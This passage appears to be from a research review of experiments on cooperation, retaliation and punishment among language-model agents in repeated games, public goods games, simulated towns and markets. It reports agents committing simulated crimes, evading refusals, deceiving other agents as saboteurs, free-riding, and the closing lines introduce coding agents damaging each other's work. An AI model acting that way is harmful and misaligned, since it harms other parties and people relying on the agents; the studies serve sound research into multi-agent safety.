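Han and colleagues also multiplied every payoff in the game by the same number, which leaves the incentives unchanged. Grok 4.20 cooperated in 27% to 91% of its moves, depending on the multiplier. When no payoff was larger than 1, all five models cooperated more if the prompt called them selfish than if it called them cooperative. The thresholds in deterrence theory depend only on ratios between payoffs, so they don't account for this effect of scale. A penalty that deters these models when payoffs are in the hundreds might fail when the same payoffs are scaled down to fractions.

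Nobody can retaliate after the last round of a game of known length, so a model's behavior in that round hints at whether the prospect of retaliation had kept it cooperating. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) ran such games with 25 models. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87% of the time in the first round, stayed above 54% through the ninth and never cooperated in the tenth and last. An agent restrained by future consequences would behave this way, and a threat can deter such an agent. Claude Opus 4.6 started at almost 100% and still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round, which means that much of its cooperation did not depend on a threat. Affonso adds that it may not have reasoned backwards from the end. GPT-5 Nano cooperated in less than 3% of games in every round, so there was almost no cooperation for the threat of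 retaliation to protect.

### When copies defect together

Many of these experiments pair a model with itself, and copies of a model tend to act alike. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) mentions a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which the agents could communicate. They all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards. Anthropic gives no figures and does not name the model, so the result shows that simultaneous defection can happen but not how often. Similarly, in another Anthropic experiment, 30 agents built on one model started work on a computer game at the same moment, and 18 gave their branch of the code the same name.

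Which policies recover cooperation after an error depends on whether one player defects or both do. The theory of errors assumes that players err independently, so usually only one defects at a time. If both defect in the same round, two tit-for-tat players keep defecting until another error occurs, while two win-stay lose-shift players return to cooperation in the next round. Agents built on the same model may err together, so they may need a rule for resuming cooperation after everyone has defected. A test that forces only one agent to defect would not show whether they have such a rule.

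### Models that write a whole strategy

In 2025, Willis and colleagues had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet write complete strategies instead of single moves. Both models were released in 2024 and are long outdated. The researchers asked for aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies, 25 of each, under three styles of prompt. The default prompt described the game. A second, "Refine", had the model criticise and rewrite its strategy. The third, "Prose", described a real-world situation such as a trade negotiation and avoided game theory terms. Programs then played the strategies in matches of 1,000 rounds, with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

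Most of the cooperative strategies resembled tit-for-tat, so aggression against them was unprofitable. With the default prompt, GPT-4o's aggressive strategies averaged 2.09 a round against its cooperative ones, which averaged 1.55. The aggressors would have earned about 3 by cooperating. Whether aggression works therefore depends on whether an agent wants to beat its opponent or to earn as much as it can.

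The researchers then repeated the matches with a 10% chance that each move would be reversed. The table shows what two cooperative strategies earned when playing each other with the default prompt. The last three rows are benchmarks, calculated from the payoffs, for judging the first two.

| Pair of players | Payoff per round, no errors | Payoff per round, 10% errors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, cooperative | 3.00 | 2.62 |
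| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, cooperative | 2.99 | 2.07 |
| Two unconditional cooperators | 3.00 | 2.89 |
| Two tit-for-tat players | 3.00 | 2.25 |
| Two unconditional defectors | 1.00 | 1.29 |

The errors alone reduced payoffs very little, as the unconditional cooperators' results show. Nearly all of the loss came from retaliation against mistakes. GPT-4o's strategies were forgiving enough to do better than tit-for-tat. Claude's strategies did worse than tit-for-tat, which suggests that they answered a mistake with more than one defection. Willis and colleagues estimate that about half of the rounds played by Claude's strategies ended in mutual defection.

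The prompt's wording made a large difference to Claude. Its cooperative strategies from the Prose prompt earned 2.64 when playing each other without errors and 2.51 with errors, a far smaller drop. Willis and colleagues suggest that a real-world description helped the model allow for accidents. If so, someone might get a forgiving policy by describing the agent's working situation without mentioning game theory.

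### Which attitudes win

Willis and colleagues used a Moran process, a simple model of selection from genetics, to see which attitude would spread. Each of the twelve players has an attitude, and for every match it draws one of the 25 strategies written for that attitude. After all the players have played each other, the simulation picks one with probability proportional to its total payoff, and a copy of it replaces a player chosen at random. This repeats until all twelve players share an attitude. If payoffs made no difference, an attitude's chance of taking over would equal its share of the starting population.

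GPT-4o's payoffs show how much the starting mix matters. Take eight aggressive players, two cooperative and two neutral, all using the default prompt without errors. An aggressive player meets seven others like itself, two cooperators and two neutrals, so its average payoffs per round add up to

7 × 1.81 + 2 × 2.09 + 2 × 2.26 = 21.37.

A cooperative player gets

8 × 1.55 + 1 × 3.00 + 2 × 2.99 = 21.38.

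Neither kind has an advantage, and aggressors took over in 66% of the runs, close to their starting share of 67%. With four players of each kind, the totals are 22.83 and 27.16, and aggressors took over in only 14% of the runs. Players who retaliate gain from playing each other, so they need enough partners of their own kind to make up for what they lose to aggressors.

*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) repeated the experiment on four models from 2025 and 2026, with 500 runs per condition instead of the original 100. The next table gives the percentage of runs with the default prompt in which the aggressive attitude took over.

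| Model | 4 of 12 aggressive, no errors | 4 of 12 aggressive, 10% errors | 8 of 12 aggressive, no errors | 8 of 12 aggressive, 10% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If payoffs made no difference | 33 | 33 | 67 | 67 |
| GPT-4o | 14 | 16 | 66 | 59 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 | 15 | 36 | 41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 24 | 12 | 60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | 20 | 24 | 61 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 | 31 | 36 | 63 |
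| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2 | 14 | 22 | 52 |

Without errors, the newer models' aggressive strategies did badly even when they started as the majority. Errors removed most of that disadvantage. Willis and colleagues think that noise hides aggression, since a victim can no longer be sure that a defection was deliberate. Their payoffs suggest that the aggressive strategies also caught up because errors led cooperators to retaliate against each other. With errors, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's aggressive strategies earned about the same from cooperators as before (1.45, up from 1.42), while cooperators earned almost a third less from each other.

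It is doubtful whether newer models handle errors any better. Zúñiga Bolívar measures how much errors reduce the share of runs that cooperative strategies win, starting from equal numbers. Across the three prompts, errors reduced that share by an average of 6 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 13 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a difference too small to be statistically reliable. But this measure leaves out the wins that errors take from neutral strategies, which behave almost exactly like cooperative ones. Errors increased the share of runs won by aggressive strategies by an average of 17 points for the newer model and 12 for the older.

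Aggressive wins can also lead to different payoffs. When populations started with an aggressive majority and played without errors, the Refine prompt raised the aggressive share of wins for Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 12% to 59%. But two of the rewritten aggressive strategies earned 2.43 a round from each other, up from 1.00 before the rewriting. Much of the self-criticism apparently made the aggressive strategies more cooperative. A population taken over by the rewritten strategies therefore earns much more than one made up of the original aggressive strategies, although the results count both as aggressive.

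### Imitation in groups of 4 and 64

Two-player matches suit retaliation, because a player who stops cooperating hurts only the opponent who defected. In their 2026 study, Willis and colleagues simulated 512 users whose assistants play in groups. Each user picks one of three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini) and tells it to be either collective or selfish. The assistants then run strategies that the chosen model has written in advance for one of three 20-round games:

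- In the public goods game, each player keeps one unit or contributes it. The game doubles all contributions and divides them equally among everyone, including those who kept their unit.
- In the collective-risk game, everyone receives two units if at least half of the group contributes.
- In the common-pool game, players harvest a stock that grows back, and heavy harvesting can wipe it out for good.

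After four games, each user compares earnings with another user picked at random and may copy that person's model and instruction. The probability of copying is 50% if the two earned the same, and ranges from 27% to 73% depending on the difference in their earnings. Each simulation ran for 2,000 of these generations, with rare random changes of model or instruction, and the researchers ran 100 simulations for each game and group size. The table shows welfare, which is the group's total payoff scaled from 0% (lowest possible) to 100% (highest possible), and the share of users who ended up choosing the collective instruction.

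| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Common pool | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

Even the 23% in the middle row is a failure, because the simulated groups did no better than a group whose 64 players all defect in every round, which scores about 24%. The worst result in the collective-risk game comes when the group falls one contributor short, because the other players' contributions are then wasted.

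Players in these games see only a count of cooperators, so they can't aim their retaliation. This was true in groups of both 4 and 64, so anonymity alone can't explain the gap between them. But anonymous retaliation is much weaker in a larger group. In the public goods game with n players, a player who keeps a unit gains 1 − 2/n, and each player who stops contributing in response reduces the defector's payoff by 2/n. In a group of 4, the gain is 0.5 and one retaliator removes all of it. In a group of 64, the gain is 0.97 and each retaliator removes only 0.03, so it takes 31 retaliators to cancel the gain, and they harm the remaining cooperators as much as the defector.

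Willis and colleagues print the program closest to each model's average collective strategy for the public goods game. All three programs keep cooperating as long as roughly half of the group does, so in a group of 64 they would not react to a lone defector. This keeps cooperation from collapsing after every mistake, but it also lets any single member defect without retaliation.

Willis and colleagues explain the better results in small groups by group selection. A group of four sometimes consists entirely of collective assistants, who then earn so much that others copy them. This almost never happens in groups of 64. If lucky groupings were the main cause, playing more games per generation should weaken the effect, because luck averages out. But with 16 games instead of four, welfare in groups of four barely changed, falling from 65% to 63% in the public goods game and from 91% to 90% in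 the common-pool game. This makes it more likely that small groups also do better because players give up less by cooperating and each act of retaliation has a larger effect. A version of the game in which players could see who defected and respond to that player alone would help test this.

Zúñiga Bolívar notes that this study appears to conflict with the two-player results, where cooperative strategies usually won, and asks whether population size or the selection method explains the difference. The number of players in each game might also explain it, and is what we would suspect first based on the theory of retaliation.

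### Who compares with whom

Seeing who defected helps little if players cannot penalize that player alone. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026), six players with 40 units each paid into a common fund over ten rounds. If the fund fell short of 120, a catastrophe might destroy all their savings. Everyone could see what each player had paid, but the only way to respond was to pay less, which hurt the whole group.

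The five models in this study often did not do even that. The researchers grouped each model with five scripted partners who never paid anything, so the fund could not reach its target and every payment was wasted. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna each paid about 8 units before giving up, which could be a reasonable amount to spend on finding out what the partners would do. Qwen3-235B and Grok 4.20 paid about 30 units and kept paying after success had become impossible. Qwen3-235B paid more when its partners gave nothing than when they gave the maximum, a pattern that gives free-riders no reason to fear retaliation.

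Huynh and colleagues also calculated which model would spread by imitation, which depended on whom the agents could copy. Within any one group, the agent that pays least ends up with the most. In a population of just six agents, who all play together, imitation therefore favoured Qwen3-235B, which usually skipped its payment in the last round. When the risk of catastrophe was 90%, the groups that imitation produced reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% for groups of randomly chosen models. In a population of 30, agents could also compare themselves with members of other groups, including groups that had reached the target. At moderate and high risk, imitation then favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which almost always paid exactly its share.

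### Reputation and costly punishment

In a donor game, players can withhold a benefit from a particular offender. One agent decides how much to give to another, who receives more than the donor gives up. Partners change, so the recipient can't repay the donor directly, and a generous donor benefits only if later donors reward it. A donor that gives less to agents that were stingy in the past is following a conditional retaliation policy on behalf of other agents.

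Vallinder and Hughes ran this game in 2024 with populations of language model agents over ten generations. According to *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), the better-earning half of the agents survived each generation, and new agents wrote their strategies after receiving advice from the survivors. The agents were built on three models that are now old. Cooperation rose with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not rise reliably with Gemini 1.5, and fell with GPT-4o. When Vallinder and Hughes added costly punishment, which let an agent spend some of its own resources to reduce another's, the Claude agents earned still more, but agents built on the other two models did not benefit.

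Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that the design leaves some doubt about why cooperation rises. New agents rewrite the strategies they inherit, and a model may gradually make those strategies more generous whether or not generous agents earn more. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* controls for this with a neutral condition without selection, where an equal rise in cooperation would show that selection is not the cause.

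Later work has varied both the punishment and the selection. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025), researchers assigned fixed rules to groups of eight agents. Some agents had to punish defectors and anyone who failed to punish, and they identified their targets reliably. When the researchers let the model set the size of the penalty, defectors took over by the second iteration, apparently because the penalties were too small to outweigh the gain from defecting. Cooperation won only when the researchers specified larger penalties. Because every agent started with an assigned rule, the experiment shows which rules spread under given penalties, but not whether models would choose to punish.

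Huynh and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Celiktemel, Vallinder, Hughes and others in which prompts evolved under selection. The prompts moved towards defection when individual agents were selected, but stayed cooperative when whole groups were selected. A company that keeps or drops whole teams of agents based on their joint results might therefore end up with different policies from one that ranks the agents within each team.

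### What imitation models leave out

Willis and colleagues present their 2026 results as a guide to risks, not a forecast of what users will do. Their simulated users care only about payoffs, receive truthful information about what others earned and can switch models freely. Real users have habits, contracts and brand loyalties, and may prefer an assistant that behaves decently even if it earns them less. The simulated assistants can't talk to each other, and strategies stay fixed during a game. Communication might help them agree on restraint, though the agents in Anthropic's prisoner's dilemma could communicate and still defected together.

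Imitation is also gradual, with one user copying another, whereas a developer can change every user's policy at once by updating a model. Affonso measured cooperation rates of 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini and 6.3% for the later GPT-5 Mini. Among Google's small models, the rate rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. If a population had settled into cooperation under one version, an update could cause a large share of its members to start defecting overnight, before any user had copied another.

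## Experiments: does punishment deter language model agents?

In most of the games so far, an agent could respond to defection only by withdrawing its own cooperation. Economists have also studied public goods games with costly punishment. In a common version, four people each receive 20 tokens a round for ten rounds and decide how many to put in a shared pot. Every token in the pot pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four. After seeing the contributions, a player can spend one token to take three from somebody else. A player who keeps all 20 tokens gains 12 compared with contributing them all, and the others can cancel that gain by spending four tokens between them. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) cites human experiments in which the option to punish raised final-round contributions from about 3 tokens to about 15. But some free-riders retaliate against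 the cooperators who punished them. How often people punish high contributors varies between societies, and where this is common, punishment stops disciplining free-riders.

### Models in public goods games

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven agents built on the same model play a similar game for 15 rounds. In each round, every agent chose between a group whose members could sanction each other and a group whose members could not. In the sanctioning group, an agent could spend one token to take three from another member or to give another member one. If all seven joined that group, an agent that contributed nothing would gain about 15 tokens, and the other six could cancel the gain by spending one token each to punish it.

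| Players | Average contribution, out of 20 | Chose the sanctioning group | Contributed 5 or less | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans, in an earlier experiment | 18.3 | 93% by the end | near 0% by the end | 1.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | almost 100% | 0% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0% | 0.00 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 69% | 0.60 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 51% | 0.08 |
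| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 70% | 30% | 0.88 |

Every model rewarded more than it punished, the reverse of what people did. Most of the reasoning models also free-rode to some extent, which none of the four ordinary models did. A threat of punishment can't deter an agent that can move somewhere the threat doesn't apply. When o1-mini chose the group without sanctions, its reasoning was that nothing there enforced cooperation, so it should contribute nothing.

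These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and free-riding no longer distinguishes reasoning models from other models. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that newer models nearly always defected in one-round games, with or without reasoning. But they prompted each model to maximise its own points, whereas the 2025 prompt gave no goal.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues take models' preference for rewards over punishments as a reason to doubt that they understand deterrence. I don't think the ratio of punishments to rewards can settle that, because an agent that rewards only high contributors is also retaliating conditionally, by withholding a benefit from free-riders. Retaliating this way destroys no tokens, since a reward moves a token from one agent to another, while a punishment destroys one of the punisher's tokens and three of the target's. The o3-mini agents on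 high reasoning contributed enough to earn about 47.5 tokens each per round, but they earned 37, less than the 40 they would have had if nobody had contributed anything. Rewards can't account for the loss of about ten tokens, so punishment presumably does. The researchers could afford only one run of this model.

Teo ran the four-player game with six sizes of Qwen 2.5, a family of open models from 2024, ranging from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Adding the punishment stage lowered final-round contributions at every size, by 0.25 to 2.3 tokens. At three of the sizes, agents clearly punished high contributors more than low ones, which gives an agent a reason to contribute less. Only the largest model clearly punished low contributors more.

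These agents didn't seem to retaliate either. The correlation between the punishment an agent received in one round and the punishment it dealt in the next was between −0.13 and +0.12, depending on the model's size. But the punishment prompts that Teo prints list only the current round's contributions. If later rounds used the same format, the agents couldn't tell that they had been punished, so the correlation would be near zero even if they were inclined to retaliate. The program also counted every reply it couldn't read as zero punishment, which would tend to weaken any correlation. The result is therefore poor evidence that language models don't retaliate when they know another agent has punished them.

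### Rules that agents write for themselves

In *Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Tan, 2026), agents could make their own rules, but no agent in any of the 30 simulations proposed that agents give up their own resources to punish each other. The study ran ten simulations in each of three environments. Each simulation had six agents, who started with no rules and could propose and vote on them every ten rounds. One environment was a public goods game in which an agent could spend a token to take three from another. Agents did propose a 5% penalty for low contributions, but the game had no action for collecting it.

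The researchers also ran an evolutionary search, in which a language model repeatedly rewrote a set of rules and the best-scoring versions survived. The search found a form of costly punishment in which agents spend one token to punish a player who contributed less than the maximum in the previous round, and never more than one token per round.

Niranjani and colleagues infer that agents who govern themselves are reluctant to sanction their own members. The prompts suggest a more mundane explanation. The search's prompt described the punishment action and its effect, while the template that asked agents for proposals didn't mention it, although the agents' game instructions did. An overseer also removed the poorest agent every ten rounds, so paying to punish could get an agent removed.

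The evolved rules scored 0.47 in the public goods game on a measure that combines wealth, survival and conflict, compared with 0.38 for the rules agents wrote and 0.33 for no rules. It isn't clear that punishment had much to do with this, because another evolved rule told every agent to contribute all ten of its tokens in every round. If all the agents obeyed that rule and nobody ever punished, a third of the agents would survive and average wealth would be 75% of the maximum, because the overseer's victims stop earning. The score would be 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 1/3 = 0.475, almost exactly what the evolved rules achieved, so the agents hardly ever punished anyone. They may have contributed because of the threat of punishment or because a rule told them to, and Niranjani and colleagues did not test the rules without the punishment clause.

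The same rules lowered scores when the incentives changed. In one variant, the group got back only 0.75 tokens for each token contributed, so contributing made the group poorer. Agents under the evolved rules contributed anyway and scored 0.48, compared with 0.54 for agents that wrote their own rules and 0.51 for agents with no rules.

A conditional punisher seems less disruptive than other uncooperative agents. In *The Subtle Art of Defection*, Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues (2025) prompted one of four agents sharing a fishery to misbehave in one of six ways, including greed, deception and threats. Of the six, the fishery lasted longest with the punisher, which acted only when another agent overfished. However, the model never overfished when all four agents were cooperative, so this result isn't evidence of deterrence.

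### A simulated town with crime

The games above reduce punishment to a number of tokens. Emergence World, a simulation by the company Emergence AI, is much more open-ended. Ten agents with different profiles live in a town for 15 simulated days. They have more than 120 tools for talking, working, voting and committing crimes. The town has a constitution and a police station, but reporting a crime had no effect in the first season.

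In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) report that all ten agents in Emergence AI's Grok 4.1 Fast town died within four days, amid extreme violence. All ten in the GPT-5-mini town also died, but with little violence. Every agent in the Gemini 3 Flash town survived, despite fights and destroyed property. Emergence AI ran only one town per model, and judging by the logs, the agents that died appear to have run out of energy rather than been killed by other agents.

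Hyland-Wood and colleagues tested what happens when someone enforces the rules. Emergence AI had not released its simulation's code, so the researchers built a smaller version, CoordX World, from the published prompts and logs. All ten agents ran on Grok 4.20 without reasoning, which the researchers chose as a hard case. Each agent took one turn per simulated hour and had 39 tools, including four for committing crimes: punching, intimidation, theft and arson. From the second of four studies onwards, each punch or act of intimidation earned the offender 80 points of Influence, which raised its pay at work.

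The second study compared four kinds of enforcement:

- **None.** Agents could report crimes, but nothing followed.
- **Witness proof.** A report that matched a real crime succeeded with a fixed probability, taken from the rate at which police in New South Wales start legal action over that kind of crime. It was 49% for intimidation and 30% for punching.
- **Recorded proof.** Every action left a signed entry in a record, so a report of a real crime always succeeded.
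- **Refusal.** The program rejected every attempt to use a crime tool.

When a report succeeded, the offender received an immediate penalty. The agents' prompts accurately described how enforcement worked. The table gives totals for five three-day runs.

| Enforcement | Crimes | Crimes by agents other than Anchor | Reports | Successful reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 191 | 39 | 3 | 0 |
| Witness proof | 267 | 18 | 43 | 17 |
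| Recorded proof | 260 | 9 | 11 | 11 |
| Refusal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Crime was higher with punishment than without it, but this was a weak test of deterrence. Agents had to walk to the police station to report a crime, and they reported only 16% of crimes under witness proof and 4% under recorded proof. The totals also depend heavily on chance. Under recorded proof, one run had 123 crimes and another had 2. One agent, Anchor, committed about 90% of the crimes in the study. The other nine agents committed fewer crimes with punishment than without it, under both kinds of proof.

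### Better proof

In the third study, Hyland-Wood and colleagues let agents report a crime from anywhere and reran the two punishment conditions, with five two-day runs of each.

| | Witness proof | Recorded proof |
|---|---|---|
| Crimes | 154 | 118 |
| Crimes by Anchor | 126 | 107 |
| Crimes by the other nine agents | 28 | 11 |
| Reports | 50 | 39 |
| Successful reports | 21 (42%) | 36 (92%) |
| Penalties after which the offender committed another crime | 18 of 21 | 31 of 36 |
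| Crimes against agents who had reported the offender | 15 | 17 |

Agents now reported about a third of crimes. Under recorded proof, only three reports failed, and none of them matched a crime. There were fewer crimes under recorded proof than under witness proof in four of the five pairs of runs.

The penalties did not stop the agents that received them. The median time from a penalty to the same agent's next crime was one simulated hour, or its next turn. Of the eight penalties with no later crime, seven came in the last two hours of a run, when little time remained for another. Anchor committed 86% of the crimes and received 54 of the 57 penalties.

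Hyland-Wood and colleagues attribute the lower crime under recorded proof to the other nine agents. That is fair in relative terms, since those nine committed 61% fewer crimes and Anchor only 15% fewer. But Anchor committed so many crimes that it still accounts for 19 of the 36 crimes separating the two totals. The drop among the other nine could also be due to chance. Under witness proof they committed 2.8 crimes a day, about the same as the 2.6 in the second study with no enforcement. The third study had no town without enforcement for comparison, so it can only test whether better proof reduces crime, and not whether punishment does.

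The researchers also say that offenders took revenge on the agents who reported them. This may be right, but the counts don't establish it. Anchor attacked other agents so often that it would have attacked some of the reporters anyway, and many reporters were presumably victims it was already targeting. A better test would compare how often an offender attacked the same agent before and after the report. If reporting does provoke attacks, agents have a reason not to report, which would weaken the threat of punishment for everyone, as counter-punishment does in theory.

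### Why the penalties didn't work

The penalties were too small for the rate at which agents reported crimes. Hyland-Wood and colleagues put the gain from intimidation at 80 points and the cost of a successful report at 210. With a third of crimes reported and certain proof, an offender could expect to lose

0.33 × 210 ≈ 69 points,

which is less than the 80 it gained. With witness proof, the expected loss was only 0.33 × 0.486 × 210 ≈ 34. By Becker's rule, crime paid in both conditions. To remove the profit, agents would have had to report more than 38% of crimes with certain proof, or 78% with witness proof. Alternatively, the penalty could have risen from 210 to about 240 with certain proof, or about 500 with witness proof.

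So even an agent that cared only about Influence had reason to continue. It's unclear whether a larger penalty would have stopped Anchor, because Influence doesn't seem to have driven the crimes. In extra runs of the second study with the effects of Influence switched off, crime was lower than in the matching run in three of six cases and higher in the other three.

Anchor's profile told it to "manufacture productive conflict" and mentioned "physical confrontations". In its reasoning, Anchor treated a report against it as more conflict rather than as a loss. A penalty takes away points that such an agent hardly pursues, and the report that leads to the penalty gives it some of the conflict it wants. A threat deters an agent only if it puts at risk something the agent's instructions make it value. A day's exclusion from the town might deter Anchor, although exclusion would also prevent its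 crimes by making them impossible.

If the fall in crime among the other nine is real, the wording of the prompt may have caused it rather than the proof itself. The prompt for recorded proof told agents that "a reported crime is always proven", while the prompt for witness proof said only that it "may be proven". The nine received only three penalties between them, so they had little experience of punishment to learn from. Hyland-Wood and colleagues point out that swapping the announcements could separate the two explanations, but would make one of the prompts untrue. They also cite *Law in Silico*, a 2025 study in which agents committed fewer simulated crimes in single decisions when they perceived the punishment as more severe. Telling a model about punishment may therefore deter it in some settings. The experiment in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents earned more once they could punish each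 other also suggests that not every model will behave like Grok.

I put little weight on the exact numbers because the study covers one model and, in effect, one persistent offender, with five runs per condition and large differences between runs. Two of the authors designed the protocol that keeps the signed record, and all three designed the rules that run on it. They registered their hypotheses before the main runs and published the code and logs, which leaves less room for selective reporting. I most trust the finding that near-certain proof did not stop an agent instructed to seek conflict, because it is the least flattering to their signed record.

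### Refusing the act instead of punishing it

No crimes occurred in the refusal condition's eight runs across the first two studies because the program rejected attempts to commit them. The absence of crime is therefore not evidence about the agents' dispositions. The 124 rejected attempts are more informative, since Anchor made 109 of them even though it had been told in its prompt that the crime tools would not work.

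The first study also tested partial refusal, in which the program allowed each kind of crime up to a limit. In one run, the agents used up the allowance for intimidation and moved on to punching. A rule that blocks only the most common harmful act may therefore lead agents to commit a different one. Full refusal did not ensure a town's survival, since one of the three towns that had it collapsed because its agents ran out of energy. A signed record without refusal or punishment made no clear difference to crime.

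Prevention needs a precise list of forbidden acts. In the example of the two purchasing agents, the supplier could refuse requests above the quota, but a program can't check in the same way whether B's agent is sending misleading information about discounts. Agents in CoordX World could likewise insult or mislead each other with permitted tools. For harms like these, parties still have to rely on retaliation or on the other agent's good behaviour.

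### Mediators and contracts

Agents can also agree to arrangements that remove the gain from defecting. Tewolde and colleagues compared several of these arrangements in four games, including a prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0.

A mediator is a program to which players can hand over their move. Suppose players know it will cooperate for both of them if both delegate, and defect for a player who delegates alone. If B delegates, A gets 2 by delegating too and at most 1 by playing for itself. The mediator prevents defection between players who both use it, but it relies on the threat of defection to get them to use it. Tennenholtz's program, which defects unless the other program's code is identical to its own, relies on the same threat.

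A contract changes the payoffs. The players might agree, for example, that anyone who defects gives the other player 2 points. Against a cooperator, defecting then yields 3 − 2 = 1, while cooperating yields 2. Against a defector, cooperating yields 0 + 2 = 2, while defecting yields 1. Cooperation is now better whatever the other player does. The contract acts as a punishment in which defection is always proven and the penalty is always collected, and the transfer compensates the victim instead of destroying value.

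In *CoopEval*, six models proposed mediators or contracts, voted on them and then decided whether to use the winner. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) tested a similar set of arrangements in a market. Its 18 agents, all built on DeepSeek-V3, each produced one of three goods and had to barter for the other two. An agent could accept a trade, reject it, or take the other agent's goods without delivering its own. The market ran for 200 rounds. From round 51, Ng and Shen added agents that always cheated, and there were 16 of these by the end.

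The next table compares the results. For *CoopEval*, 0% means everyone defects and 100% means everyone cooperates. The market figures are the total utility of an average honest agent.

| Arrangement | Tewolde and colleagues, four games | Ng and Shen, market |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 1209 |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% | part of every condition |
| Reputation | 23–32% | 1105 |
| Mediator | 70% | 1556 |
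| Contracts | 80% | 1130 |
| Choosing whom to trade with | not tested | 1352 |
| Regulator that fines and suspends | not tested | 1288 |
| Court that hears complaints for a fee | not tested | 852 |
| Costly punishment by other agents | not tested | 685 |

The studies' results agree on mediators but differ on contracts, which did best in the games but slightly worse than no formal arrangement in the market. Differences between the two settings explain much of this. Agents in the market could see how each partner had behaved before and refuse to trade with cheats, so they already cooperated a good deal without contracts, which left contracts less to add. Contracts also took more work in the market, where agents had to propose and sign a separate one for each trade, than in the games, where a single vote settled the contract. With contracts, market agents completed only 2,717 trades, compared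 with 12,563 without them, and breached 21% of the contracts that came due. The breach penalty was 6 points, twice the value of one unit of a good.

Costly punishment, which let an agent anonymously spend 1 point to take 3 from any other agent, did by far the worst in the market. Ng and Shen blame second-order free-riding, since each agent would rather leave the punishing to others. That can't be the full explanation, because if nobody had punished, the market should have done about as well as it did with no arrangement. Instead, honest agents earned 189 points in the first 50 rounds, compared with 318 without punishment, before any of the permanent cheats had arrived. Either the agents spent a lot on punishing each other, or the possibility of punishment somehow discouraged trade.

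Cheaper ways to penalise cheats worked better. Agents earned more than in the plain market when they could replace their links to cheats with links to more reliable partners, and slightly more when a regulator imposed the fines, so that no agent had to pay to punish another.

Ng and Shen ran each condition only once, so small differences mean little. When they replaced the fixed cheats in the mediated market with agents prompted to sabotage it, the first version of these saboteurs raised honest agents' utility by 14%. Contracts' 7% shortfall could easily be due to chance, but costly punishment's 43% shortfall is less likely to be. The most successful saboteurs lowered utility by 13%, partly by telling agents that their partners were saving their best deals for someone else. Agents lost trust in each other and traded less, which the mediator couldn't prevent even though it could guarantee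 a trade.

The *CoopEval* results also support ordinary retaliation more strongly than the table suggests. When Tewolde and colleagues simulated users switching to the models that earned the most, repeated play reached 99% of the cooperative payoff, about the same as mediators and contracts. Much of the original gap came from weaker models such as GPT-4o, which often failed to respond sensibly to the incentives. Reputation worked less well because a good record brought little benefit. When partners changed every round, models defected against 80–100% of the partners that had just defected, but they also cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with those that had no record.

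### When the enforcer cheats

Refusal, mediators and recorded proof all depend on whoever runs them. Hyland-Wood and colleagues tested this in their fourth study by dividing the ten agents among three organisations. One organisation, which included Anchor, hosted the town. Its program refused crimes, kept the only log and judged all reports. In a second condition, the researchers programmed the host to let its own agents commit crimes, delete them from the log and file false reports against other organisations' agents.

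No crimes occurred in five runs with an honest host. With a cheating host, Anchor committed 71 crimes, 39 of them against agents of its own organisation. The host rejected all 42 complaints about these crimes and upheld all 55 of its own false reports, penalising innocent agents 55 times.

The researchers then replaced the central log with a record that each organisation checked for itself. An action took effect only if both other organisations accepted it, and a report succeeded only if the organisations other than the accused agent's could find the crime in the record. The same cheating now produced no crimes and no false convictions, which the researchers acknowledge follows from the design.

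The researchers expected the victims either to stop reporting crimes once their reports had failed or to strike back. Instead, the victims' organisations filed 3 complaints on the first day and 24 on the second. They attempted 5 crimes against the host's agents, compared with 6 when the host was honest, and nobody proposed expelling an agent of the cheating organisation. This is some evidence that these agents don't readily retaliate when an authority fails them. However, their prompt stated that the program would refuse any crime and that the record would prove any reported one, so they had reason to think that complaining could help and that striking back was useless.

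The shared record has a weakness that the scripted cheating did not exploit. Since every other organisation must accept an action before it takes effect, one organisation could halt the town by rejecting everything. The others could see from the record who was responsible, but they would still need a way to penalise obstruction.

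## Simulated conflicts: sabotage between coding agents and crises between model-run states

In the last of the simulated-town studies, the agents were told in their prompts that the program would block any crime. Anthropic has also studied coding agents that had no such rule, and they damaged each other's work.

### Three coding agents and one program

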